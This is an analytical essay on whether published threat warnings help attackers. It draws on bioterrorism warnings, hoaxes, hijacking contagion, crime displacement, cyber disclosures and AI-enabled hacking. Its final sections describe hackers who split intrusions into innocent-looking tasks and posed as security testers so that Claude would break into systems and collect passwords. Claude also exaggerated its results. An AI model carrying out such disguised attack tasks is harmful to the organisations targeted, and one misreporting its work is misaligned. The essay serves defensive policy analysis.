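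Leitenberg's main complaint is that the warnings were wrong. Throughout the late 1990s, officials and experts repeatedly called a biological attack inevitable and described the weapons as cheap and simple. Government agencies and private institutes then ran exercises whose assumptions favored the attackers. In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, each patient infected ten other people, about three times the historical average. For a later exercise, Leitenberg asked the former head of a Western biodefence laboratory how long a not very competent group would need to grow the virus, and was told ten years to never.

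An exaggerated warning is closer to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy than to an information hazard. Americans said that terrorists would want these weapons and could easily make them. Al-Qaeda did come to want them but did not find them easy to make. A more realistic account might have put al-Zawahiri off or convinced him to spend more than $4,000. If it would have put him off, the exaggeration wasted some of al-Qaeda's time.

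The phrase "single greatest factor" is hard to defend. Aum Shinrikyo began its biological program in 1990, several years before the period of exaggeration that Leitenberg documents, so it did not get the idea from Cohen. Its program also failed, though it had far more money than al-Qaeda. Real outbreaks can also give attackers the idea. Harmouch quotes al-Qaeda commentary on COVID-19 that dwelt on ruined economies and on armies pinned down by "an invisible enemy".

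Mowatt-Larssen's work suggests a different objection to Leitenberg. He argues that al-Qaeda's leaders chose weapons for their effect on particular targets and cared little about how easy they were to get. As evidence, he cites al-Zawahiri's decision to cancel a planned gas attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better". If Mowatt-Larssen is right, telling such people that a weapon is easy to make should have little effect on them. But al-Zawahiri wrote in his message that the weapons came to al-Qaeda's notice because they were said to be easy to produce, and he then asked for the cheapest way to start. Ease probably did matter to him, though only among weapons he considered destructive enough.

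Some people accept that the warnings were exaggerated but defend them anyway. According to Leitenberg, they argue that politicians will not pay for defences unless somebody frightens them. Leitenberg reports that by early 2009 the United States had authorised $57 billion for preventing and defending against biological weapons. Most of that followed the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people, so the earlier warnings were at most part of the reason for the spending. They probably contributed, since Dark Winter was among the influences on Vice President Dick Cheney, whose office drove the Bush administration's emphasis on bioterrorism.

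It is even harder to say how many attacks the money prevented. Harmouch quotes Michael Morell, a former acting CIA director, who gave American intelligence agencies most of the credit for the absence of further al-Qaeda attacks on the United States, biological or otherwise. Morell may be right, though having run one of those agencies may have biased him. But the invasion that closed the Kandahar laboratory was a response to the September 11 hijackings, not to a warning about anthrax.

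Warnings can also lead defenders to prepare for the wrong threat. Before September 2001, security advisers told the director of the World Trade Center that the coming threat was chemical and biological. The director bought protective suits and trained the security staff for it.

### The anthrax hoaxes of 1998 and 1999

Hoaxes are a simpler test than weapons programs of whether a warning gives people the idea, because a hoaxer needs little more than the idea and an envelope. FBI officials told Congress that the bureau had opened 74 investigations involving weapons of mass destruction in 1997, of which 22 were biological. In 1998 it opened 181, of which 112 were biological. The total rose to more than 250 in 1999. Most of the threats were hoaxes, and anthrax was the most common choice.

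These figures count investigations, so they depend partly on how readily people called the police and how seriously the police took the calls. After a year of frightening news, an office worker might report a powder they would once have thrown away. Such reports could explain some of the increase, but they are less likely to explain a fivefold rise in biological cases in a single year, because people would probably have reported a written anthrax threat in 1997 too.

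Both Cohen's broadcast and a widely reported arrest came just before the rise. In February 1998, FBI agents near Las Vegas arrested Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white supremacist ties, on suspicion of possessing anthrax, but the material turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain. The two events were only three months apart, so yearly totals can't show which mattered more. Weekly counts might, because an arrest should produce a sudden jump, while a long run of official warnings should produce a more gradual rise.

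The arrest seems the more likely trigger for hoaxes in particular. Cohen told viewers that real anthrax could kill a city, but that information is of little practical use to someone who has no anthrax. Coverage of the arrest was more useful to a hoaxer because it showed that mere suspicion of anthrax could bring out federal agents and television cameras. Each hoax that emptied a building and made the news could then have shown this again. Official warnings still contributed by helping to make police and reporters treat mentions of anthrax as an emergency.

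Some of these threats then entered the evidence about terrorism. Leitenberg complains that statistics from the period counted hoaxes as biological events. In 1997 a Defense Science Board study, written for the Pentagon, cited a hoax in Washington to demonstrate "the breadth of the weaponry" available to terrorist groups. If publicity prompts a hoax and an analyst counts it as a biological incident, the next warning will appear better supported even though no one has come closer to a weapon.

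### Measuring imitation

Al-Zawahiri's message is one case, and the hoax counts are crude, but researchers have measured imitation more carefully with attacks that are frequent and well dated. In *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986), the sociologist Robert Holden studied hijackings from 1968 to 1972, when they were common in the United States. He separated hijackers who wanted to be flown somewhere, often Cuba, from those who wanted a ransom, and used a mathematical model in which each hijacking could raise the rate of later attempts. Successful hijackings in the United States were followed by more attempts of the same type, while unsuccessful ones had no measurable effect.

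The match between types matters because a month of lax airport security, for example, could make hijackings cluster but would be less likely to make ransom hijackings follow other ransom hijackings in particular. The difference between successes and failures also suggests that imitators responded to how well the method worked, not just to hearing about it.

*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015), by Sherry Towers and colleagues, applied a similar model to more recent American attacks. In the model, the expected number of attacks on a given day was a background rate plus a contribution from each earlier attack, which shrank over time. They estimated that a mass killing with firearms raised the chance of another for an average of 13 days and led to at least 0.30 new ones. If the number is exactly 0.30, each spontaneous attack starts a chain averaging 1/(1 − 0.30), or about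 1.43, attacks, including itself. Imitation would then account for about three in ten attacks, but each chain would die out.

Towers and colleagues found no such effect for shootings with fewer deaths, which rarely become national news. This fits the idea that publicity spreads the attacks, although they did not measure what any attacker had watched or read. However, Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek (2018) re-examined mass killings from 2006 to 2013 and found no convincing evidence of short-term contagion, since random events also cluster sometimes. Holden's result is more persuasive here because chance clustering would not favour successful hijackings over failed ones.

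All of this research concerns attacks that happened, whereas a forecast has no successful attack to copy. If Holden's results extend from hijackers to other criminals, a case report about a lucrative fraud should be more tempting than a prediction that somebody might try one, and a report about a failed attack should be the least tempting. Tenet's account of Aum also fits this pattern, since the subway attack had worked well enough to kill people.

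### Which attackers are open to suggestion?

A warning can have the most influence on people who already want to cause harm or alarm but have not chosen a method, especially if trying a new one is cheap. Hoaxers fit this description almost perfectly. Al-Qaeda in 1999 fit it fairly well, because its leaders wanted a weapon that could kill large numbers of people, had not managed to get a nuclear one, and could try something else for a few thousand dollars.

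A public warning is much less likely to give experts the idea for an attack, because they already know the options. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the 2001 anthrax letters were the work of Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins had worked with anthrax for twenty years and already knew it was dangerous, as would a government with its own weapons programme.

When a method is difficult, the people most open to suggestion are therefore often the least able to act on it. Al-Zawahiri had the idea in April 1999 and money by May, but more than two years later, on the best public evidence, his recruits still lacked a usable strain. An AI system that supplied the missing skill would weaken this barrier. Hijackers in 1970 did not face it, because many people could carry a gun onto an airliner once somebody had shown that it worked.

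## Do attackers switch targets or methods when defences are announced?

On 5 January 1973, US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, which made it much harder to carry a gun onto an airliner. Airports around the world soon did the same. There had been more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports an immediate and lasting drop of almost 11 a quarter.

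That figure doesn't show what the would-be hijackers did next. Some may have given up, while others may have taken hostages on the ground instead, which would be displacement. A defence can also make targets it doesn't cover safer, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. For example, after car owners in six large American cities began fitting tracking devices, theft fell even for owners who had not bought one. A thief can't easily tell which cars have a tracker, so every car becomes riskier to steal. Clarke and Weisburd, who introduced the term, suggested that diffusion may be as common as displacement.

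### Metal detectors and embassy walls

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for displacement in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their method, a vector autoregression with intervention analysis, predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type, and tests whether the numbers shifted when a policy began. In its simplest form, the model is

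yₜ = c + Ayₜ₋₁ + Bzₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ lists the numbers of hijackings, kidnappings, assassinations and so on in quarter t, and c is a set of constants. A captures how last quarter's attacks of each type affect this quarter's. zₜ is 0 before a policy starts and 1 afterwards, so B gives the change associated with the policy in the number of attacks of each type. eₜ is random variation.

After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell by 14 a quarter, but hostage-takings that did not involve planes rose by almost 12 and assassinations by 7. An official who counted only hijackings would have seen a clear success. Sandler considers the new attacks more harmful to society than the ones they replaced, but that depends on how one weighs them, since TWA flight 847, hijacked in 1985, had 153 people on board, while an assassin usually has one target.

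The United States fortified its embassies in October 1976. Attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, according to Sandler, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside their guarded compounds increased.

This method can't separate a policy's effects from those of anything else that changed at the same time. Other changes are unlikely to explain the fall in hijackings, which was large and began as soon as the detectors were installed. The rise in kidnappings and assassinations is harder to attribute to the detectors, because groups that never considered hijacking a plane could account for part of it.

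Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven usable evaluations of counter-terrorism policies. In their pooled results on airport screening, hijackings fell by about 6.3 a quarter and other attacks rose by about 6.8. The average over all the findings was about one attack fewer, which was too small to distinguish from no change. But that average mixed many types of attack, so a fall in one could have cancelled out a rise in another. They found no clear effect for embassies.

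These pooled figures add less support than they seem to. Enders, Sandler or their co-author Cauley co-wrote all but one of the studies of airport screening, and the studies used much the same data. Lum and colleagues warn that the findings are not fully independent, and a single attack could count both as a bombing and as an incident with deaths. The fall in hijackings has better independent support. *Testing a Rational Choice Model* used a different method, based on the time between hijacking attempts, and also found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely. So the detectors almost certainly reduced hijackings and probably displaced some attackers, but it is uncertain how many.

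Some hijackers kept the same target but changed weapons. Sandler describes them replacing metal guns with plastic ones and grenades with bottles of flammable liquid, and notes that news coverage let other groups copy these methods quickly.

Attackers can also change their timing. After American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, attacks on American and British targets rose, then returned to their old level within months. Sandler attributes this to terrorists bringing forward attacks they had already planned. A lull usually follows while they replace what they used up, and journalists may mistake it for a sign that the raid worked.

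Evidence that terrorists move between countries is weaker. *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography* (Enders and Sandler, 2005) found no general shift in attacks from rich countries to poor ones between 11 September 2001 and the end of 2003, although many people had expected tighter security in rich countries to cause one. This was partly because rich countries had so few attacks to begin with. The paper did find a shift from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, especially in attacks on Americans. Better security at home may have contributed, but so may the invasion of Afghanistan and the war that followed.

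### How often does crime move?

Ordinary criminals seem to switch less readily than terrorists. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder by changing a place or object, for example with better locks or lighting. Of the 574 observations that could reveal displacement (crime shifting, for example to other targets or methods) or diffusion (crime also falling beyond the intended target), 26% showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to measure the size of the effect, displacement cancelled out only part of the gain.

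Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Bowers and colleagues examined extra patrols, crackdowns and other policing concentrated on small areas, and found in 2011 that nearby areas were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?*, a 2022 guide from the European Crime Prevention Network, adds that many offenders give up when they lose an easy target.

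Bennett and Wright's interviews with burglars help explain why. Only 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. Burglars also tend to know only a few neighbourhoods well, so moving to a new one takes more effort and carries more risk. A terrorist group, by contrast, has a political aim that many different attacks could serve, and members who can plan the next one together.

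However, most of these studies covered only the surrounding streets, and only for a short time, so they would not have counted a burglar who moved across the city or took up fraud. Researchers have also studied changes of method much less than changes of place. We therefore can't assume that about a quarter of AI defences will displace attackers. A person can switch to another AI model, or reopen a propaganda account on another platform, without having to learn a new neighbourhood as a burglar would.

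### Crime that falls before the defence starts

Almost all of this evidence concerns implemented defences. A published threat assessment may reveal what defenders care about without putting any obstacle in attackers' way. Researchers can isolate the effect of an announcement by looking at the period after police announce a measure but before they start it.

In *Anticipatory Benefits in Crime Prevention*, Smith, Clarke and Pease found 52 crime prevention projects with records detailed enough to show whether crime fell before the project began, and in 22 of them it did. In Vancouver, thefts and break-ins in a commuter car park fell after police announced a bicycle patrol but before it started. In the English town of Burnley, crime began to fall a month before the first security camera went up. Most of the decline then came with the first few cameras, and the last three-quarters of them made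 little further difference.

Offenders may have heard about these projects and assumed they had already started, but Smith and colleagues list nine other explanations. Police often choose a place because crime there is unusually high, and it would probably have fallen anyway. Officers may also start work early, or exaggerate the problem beforehand to win funding. Only seven of the 22 reports gave a reason for the early fall or enough information to suggest one. Crime rises and falls all the time, and Smith and colleagues don't say how many of the 52 places would have shown a drop before a date picked at random. Their total is therefore weak evidence that announcements deter people, though some individual cases are stronger evidence.

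Police in Stockton, in north-east England, used decoy cars to catch thieves and publicised them only later. Vehicle crime was already slightly lower there than in the rest of the force's area, and the gap widened once the publicity began. Because the decoys came first, this study comes closer than most to separating the effects of enforcement and publicity. Smith and colleagues caution, however, that the earlier arrests may have made the publicity believable.

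They also quote an anecdote from Laycock, who evaluated a scheme in which residents marked their belongings so that police could identify them if stolen. Burglary fell in the first year and was rising slowly again in the second when Laycock's report on the first year came out in June. National newspapers and television declared the scheme a success, and burglary dropped almost to zero for the rest of the year. As Laycock put it, "the burglars read the newspapers". This is only one scheme, but it is the closest of these cases to a published assessment, because the change in June was mainly in what people had read about the defence.

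Announcements have had less effect when weaker defences backed them. Riley and Mayhew (1980) reviewed British crime prevention advertising and found some improvement in people's knowledge and attitudes, but little change in how offenders or victims behaved. In the pooled studies of terrorism, a United Nations resolution against hijacking coincided with fewer hijackings when airports also had metal detectors, but had no demonstrable effect without them. Two American laws of 1984, one of which allowed life sentences for taking Americans hostage anywhere in the world, also had no measurable effect. Sandler attributes this to most attacks on Americans happening abroad, where the attackers had little reason to expect to face an American court.

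An announcement therefore seems to work best when it describes a specific defence and offenders have reason to believe in it. If a company reports that it has banned accounts for hospital invoice fraud, fraudsters have some evidence that it can catch them. A general statement that the company takes fraud seriously is more like the British advertising.

Police could even announce defences that barely exist. Clarke and Eck, in *Expect premature falls in crime*, say police can create early falls in crime if they understand how offenders see the situation and have a way to deceive them. Smith and colleagues imagine a campaign that shows three often-stolen car models and describes them as decoys. A thief who found an easy car to steal would then have reason to suspect it was a decoy. Nobody had tested how rarely police could use real decoys before thieves stopped believing the campaign.

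### Should defenders reveal what they are protecting?

Announcing a defence may make attackers fear being caught, but they may also use the announcement to find what the defender has left unprotected.

Suppose an attacker can hit one of two targets. A successful attack gains the attacker 10 at the first target or 6 at the second, and the defender loses the same amount. The defender can divide a 0.5 probability of stopping an attack between the targets, and openly assigns all of it to the first. The attacker now expects to gain 10 × 0.5 = 5 from attacking the first target and 6 from attacking the second, so the attacker chooses the second and the defender's expected loss is 6.

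The defender can do slightly better by making the two targets equally attractive. If the first gets p, the second gets 0.5 − p, and the attacker is indifferent when

10(1 − p) = 6(1 − (0.5 − p))

This gives p = 0.4375, which leaves 0.0625 for the second target. The expected loss is then about 5.6 wherever the attack goes.

If the defender keeps the allocation secret and the attacker assumes there is no defence, the attacker chooses the first target. The defender has put everything there, so the expected loss is only 5. But a cleverer attacker would guess that the more valuable target is better protected and would sometimes choose the other one. If both sides reason perfectly, the attacker chooses the first target 37.5% of the time and the expected loss is 5.6 again, so secrecy gains the defender nothing.

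So far the two sides have agreed about what each target is worth. Suppose instead that the defender would lose only 2 from an attack on the second target, while the attacker still values it at 6. The right-hand column of the table shows the results.

| Defence | Expected loss, targets cost the defender 10 and 6 | Expected loss, targets cost the defender 10 and 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Open, all on the first target | 6 | 2 |
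| Best open split | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Secret, attacker assumes no defence | 5 | 5 |
| Secret, attacker reasons perfectly | 5.6 | 2.5 |

In that column, publicity is better against either kind of attacker, because it steers the attack to the target the defender minds losing less. The defender might even refuse free protection. If all the existing protection is on the first target, adding a free 0.3 of protection to the second would cut the second target's value to the attacker from 6 to 4.2. The attacker would then go back to the first target, and the defender's expected loss would rise from 2 to 5.

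Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, reached similar conclusions in a more general model, in which the attacker sees the defences but the defender doesn't know which target the attacker prefers. In this model, the defender sometimes does best by leaving a location undefended, and sometimes prefers a location to be more vulnerable even if reducing the risk would cost nothing. The defender also prefers a public allocation to a secret one, because an attacker who sees the defences can respond to them, which gives the defender more influence over where the attack goes.

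The result depends on who the attackers are and what they learn. Secrecy is better if attackers are naive and want the same targets the defender most wants to protect, as in the first column, or if publishing a defence shows attackers how to beat it. A later paper, also called *Choosing what to protect*, notes that Bier and colleagues leave out how much effort an attacker puts into an attack. If reading about the defences in the first example let an attacker halve the defences' chance of working, the best open defence would have an expected loss of 7.5, compared with 5.6 for a secret one against a perfect reasoner. A company that publishes the phrases its classifier looks for helps attackers evade it, but the company could probably say that it watches for invoice fraud without giving them that help.

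Announcing defences looks much better if attackers have an alternative to attacking. Suppose the attacker in the first example could make 5.8 from honest work. Under the best announced split of defences, neither target is worth more than about 5.6 to the attacker, who therefore takes the job, and the defender loses nothing. A naive attacker who didn't know about the defences would still have attacked.

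But attackers may instead choose another victim, who is harmed while the first defender stays just as safe. This is one reason Bier and colleagues find that allocating defences centrally is better than letting each location decide for itself. Sandler makes the same argument about countries, which can spend too much on deflecting attacks towards one another. He adds that sharing intelligence without coordinating defences can make this worse, because countries that know which targets terrorists prefer get better at deflecting attacks. Public threat assessments are a form of shared intelligence, so the same could happen among AI companies that read each other's reports but build their defences separately.

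### Successful warnings that look like false alarms

When a defender persuades an attacker to take an honest job instead, there is no attack to record as evidence of that success. Intelligence scholars have long worried about this warning paradox, a kind of self-defeating warning. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) quotes Avi Shlaim's description of it, in which analysts predict a war and the enemy cancels the attack because it has lost surprise. The analysts' success is then "expressed in the falsification of its predictions", and people trust them less.

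Betts also repeats a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and every year the researcher told them there would be none. The researcher said, "I was only wrong twice." That record was excellent, but the forecasts would have been no help in 1914 or 1939, the two years they were wrong.

The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* uses "warning paradox" for a different problem, in which a correct warning doesn't lead to an adequate response. Its example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which American intelligence agencies had publicly predicted. People could see that the agencies were right because the warning hadn't prevented the invasion. If it had, many people would probably have called it alarmist. Judging forecasters by whether their predictions come true therefore favours warnings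 that don't prevent the predicted event.

Displacement can sometimes show that a threat was real. If a company warns about hospital invoice fraud and then finds none, the warning may have deterred the fraudsters, or there may never have been any. If people using the same bank accounts start sending fake invoices to schools, the threat to hospitals was probably real.

Changes in an attack's timing are harder to interpret. Israel's military command considered an attack more likely in May 1973, when none came, than that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. Betts, citing a personal communication from the political scientist Michael Handel, writes that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility over the earlier alarm and could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. In a study of the war, Handel concluded that the conditions and perceptions of Israel's decision makers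 had made the surprise inevitable.

The alarm in May may have been justified. If Egypt was ready to attack and held off because Israel seemed prepared, the alarm delayed the attack by five months, until the October war. If Egypt had no such plan, it was a false alarm. Elazar lost credibility without anyone establishing which it was.

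## What do hackers do after a report about AI-enabled attacks?

When a software company announces a security flaw so that customers will install the fix, hackers can read the announcement too. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) measured attacks before and after flaws became public, using data from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. The data recorded the programs those computers had downloaded, including malicious ones that nobody recognised at the time. Bilge and Dumitras later searched these records and found 18 flaws that hackers had exploited before the flaws became public. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and 15 of the flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. Once the flaws were public, attacks using them increased by up to 100,000 times.

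Better detection probably explains some of that growth. The search started from files that Symantec's products could recognise, and Symantec could write better detection rules for a flaw after its disclosure. The attacks may also have prompted some of the disclosures, because people are more likely to notice a flaw that hackers are using more often. But detection alone could explain the largest increases only if Symantec had missed almost every early attack. Bilge and Dumitras also found that exploits for 42% of the flaws they tracked were detected within 30 days of disclosure, and concluded that criminals follow disclosures closely.

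Hackers seem to have become faster since then. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's estimates of the time between a patch and the first attack. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) measures how long published flaws take to reach the security firm VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* does the same for the US government's list.

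| Measure | Source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Average time from patch to first attack | Google | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Median time to VulnCheck's list | Garrity | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Median time to the US government's list | Rapid7 | 8.5 days | 5 days |

The negative figure means that, on average, attacks now begin a week before a patch exists. Hackers who attack that early usually can't have learned about the flaw from its announcement. In the first half of 2026, 23% of the flaws that joined VulnCheck's list showed signs of attack by the day they were published. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put that share at 24% for 2024 and 29% for 2025, so it has no clear trend. The announcement could have helped hackers attack the other three-quarters.

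However, as far as anyone knows, hackers never exploit most published flaws. For every 100 flaws published in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added only 1.4 to its list of exploited flaws. The number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months, but hackers exploited about 200 of them within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. Flaws that researchers found with AI received a lot of publicity, but hackers exploited only 14 of 1,061, which is close to the usual rate. Hackers seem to look for the few announcements they can use, and publishing more announcements has not yet led to many more attacks.

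A report that hackers are using AI agents is usually much less useful to attackers than a notice about a particular security flaw. But if the report describes a particular group, that group can learn what defenders know about it.

### The exposure of APT1

On the evening of 18 February 2013, the security firm Mandiant published a report linking a group it called APT1 to a unit of the Chinese army, and released more than 3,000 indicators of compromise. *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (Essner, 2014), a set of slides from a Mandiant employee, says the group reacted the next day. It took domains out of use, changed their registration records, removed its tools from victims' computers and planted new backdoors.

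APT1 then waited one to two months before resuming any operations, according to The Diplomat's *China Expands Cyber Spying* (2014). A few months after the report, it was working at 60–70% of its earlier level with nearly the same malware, and had broken back into some of its old victims, according to Help Net Security's *APT1 is back, attacks many of the initial U.S. corporate targets*. SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014) reports that its activity was back to normal within 160 days.

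APT1 replaced only the indicators Mandiant had published and left unchanged those it had held back. If the group had been due to replace its equipment anyway, the unpublished indicators should have changed too, so this is strong evidence that it read the report and worked through it. The unpublished indicators also let Mandiant keep watching the group. Without them, Mandiant might have mistaken a change of addresses for an end to the group's activity.

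The long pause is harder to attribute to the loss of the exposed equipment. Essner writes that all the suspected Chinese groups Mandiant tracked reacted together after the report, although it covered only one of them. This suggests an order from above, or at least shared caution. The pause also began around the Chinese New Year holiday, when activity usually drops, though Mandiant allowed for this by comparing 2013 with the three previous years.

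In January 2013, the New York Times exposed another Chinese group, APT12, by describing how it had hacked the newspaper. The group's activity returned to normal within 150 days, and by midsummer it was well above its average for 2011 and 2012. Essner found no lasting change in any group's targets or methods. APT1 seems to have lost about five months of normal work and a lot of equipment because of Mandiant's report. Mandiant was judging its own report, but it had little reason to invent a finding that the hackers came back.

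### North Korean hackers who look themselves up

Some hackers routinely check what defenders know about them. One North Korean group poses as recruiters and tricks job applicants, mostly in the cryptocurrency industry, into installing malware. On 11 March 2025, Validin, which collects data about internet infrastructure, published a blog post about Lazarus, the wider family of hackers that the group probably belongs to. About a day later, members of the group began signing up for free accounts on Validin's service.

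*Contagious Interview* (Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion), a joint study by Validin and the security firm SentinelOne, tracked the hackers through Validin's logs. Validin blocked their first accounts within about 15 minutes, but they kept returning, and it eventually left one account open to watch them. The hackers searched for 57 different terms, none of which came from the blog post, so they seem to have learned from it mainly that Validin existed.

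Most of the terms came from a public list of suspected Lazarus domains and addresses. The hackers sometimes searched for a new entry less than an hour after it appeared. Once, five accounts looked up the same domain within two minutes, apparently because one hacker had shared a link with colleagues on Slack.

The hackers changed very little after all this reading. Several of their fake recruitment sites had the same title, which made them easy to find. The hackers searched for that title, then changed it on one site and left it on others. When hosting companies took sites down, the hackers put up new ones. They also looked up domain names before buying them, probably to avoid any that defenders had already flagged.

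Milenkoski and colleagues suggest that replacing lost sites was easier than disguising all of them, and that North Korea's earnings quotas make hackers compete, so each protects only their own sites. The first explanation fits how well the operation was going. Logs from only a few of the group's servers listed more than 230 people who had responded to the fake job offers in under three months. However, the researchers could study only sites they still recognised. If a team had disguised its sites well, the researchers would have missed them and underestimated how adaptable the group was.

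### The GTG-1002 disclosure

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

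The hackers had built software that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, broke into systems, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes on it.

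Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and called this the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. It also said that Claude often exaggerated, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

The report contained no indicators of compromise, and many security researchers objected. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes critics who considered the report exaggerated or invented, and adds that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The academic commentary *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage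 attacks* objects that without indicators, other organisations couldn't check whether they had been victims.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it, but did not want to give them to the general public. He also said that people had built the software, which was the hardest part of the operation. He thought the same attacks would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

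Private sharing addresses part of the complaint. Anthropic also notified affected organisations, so the victims it knew about did not have to discover the attacks themselves. But Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude, and organisations outside its sharing agreements had no way to look for attacks Anthropic had missed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had stepped in. The 80–90% estimate does not resolve these questions, because the tools were mostly ordinary open-source software and some of the work might have been easy to automate without AI.

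Kevin Beaumont, a sharp critic, argued that existing defences could already detect the hackers' techniques. If he is right, the campaign is less alarming, but that does not mean Anthropic made it up. The September 2026 report did include indicators for several groups, though Anthropic did not link this to the criticism.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers had wanted Anthropic to catch them. Saade argued that Chinese state hackers could have used a private model, and that they might have chosen Claude to send Washington a message. If so, Anthropic delivered the message by publishing the case. A simpler explanation is that the hackers chose Claude because it was good at the work, and they had lied to it about who they were. Without evidence about their intentions, this explanation is more likely.

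### Why did autonomous hacking spread?

Anthropic ended its November report by predicting that the techniques "will proliferate", and wrote in its September 2026 report that the method "has now proliferated" across every class of attacker it investigated.

That claim is weaker than it may sound. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and one example from each class would make the claim true. After GTG-1002, Anthropic also improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks early, which may have led it to find more of them.

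The spread was probably still real, because Google independently saw something similar. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese group using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. But this doesn't mean most hackers had switched. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which drew on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, concluded that the vast majority of successful break-ins still came from basic human and organisational failures.

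The timing of the known cases can't show whether Anthropic's November report helped the method spread. The cases in the September report run from December 2025 to August 2026, all after the November report, so they offer no earlier period for comparison. The hijacking research suggests that criminals copy successes, and GTG-1002 had succeeded against some important targets. The November report also explained how the hackers divided up the work and what they told Claude, which a reader could have imitated without any indicators.

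But others had reached the same idea, and hackers were moving quickly toward it, before Anthropic published anything about GTG-1002. Researchers at New York University built a similar system earlier in 2025 to automate much of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. Klein told the same outlet that hackers were still copying and pasting from chatbots in March 2025. Klein said they began generating code faster once Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, and that by September GTG-1002 was using it to run most of an attack.

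Public tools are a better explanation for at least some of the cases. If building the software was the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation, free software that does the same job removes the main obstacle. Anthropic named one such program, PentAGI, and described a Russian-speaking criminal group that used an open-source platform to attack web applications. The suspected Chinese group that Google described used two other public tools, Hexstrike and Strix. Still, several of the attackers Anthropic described built much of their own software, including a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, and a French-speaking activist working alone.

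Stronger models could explain those cases, because a model that writes good code can also help write the software that directs it. The best recent measurements of how fast models are improving at hacking are in the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Experts spent five months building it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

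GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three models, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is very large. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller but still substantial improvement on different tests. The average success rate on tasks that required a complete attack rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

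These results can't directly explain the spread that Anthropic described. The hackers in its report used Claude, and none of the hacking cases involved the company's strongest models. The hackers also rarely had to defeat anything as well protected as Zero Energy. Many began with exposed passwords or access keys, which a weaker model can exploit. The tests do show that a new generation of models can quickly turn an attack that always fails into one that nearly always works. A similar change could have happened earlier with easier targets.

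Stolen access made the method cheaper too. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's Claude accounts, which also made the traffic appear to come from the account owners.

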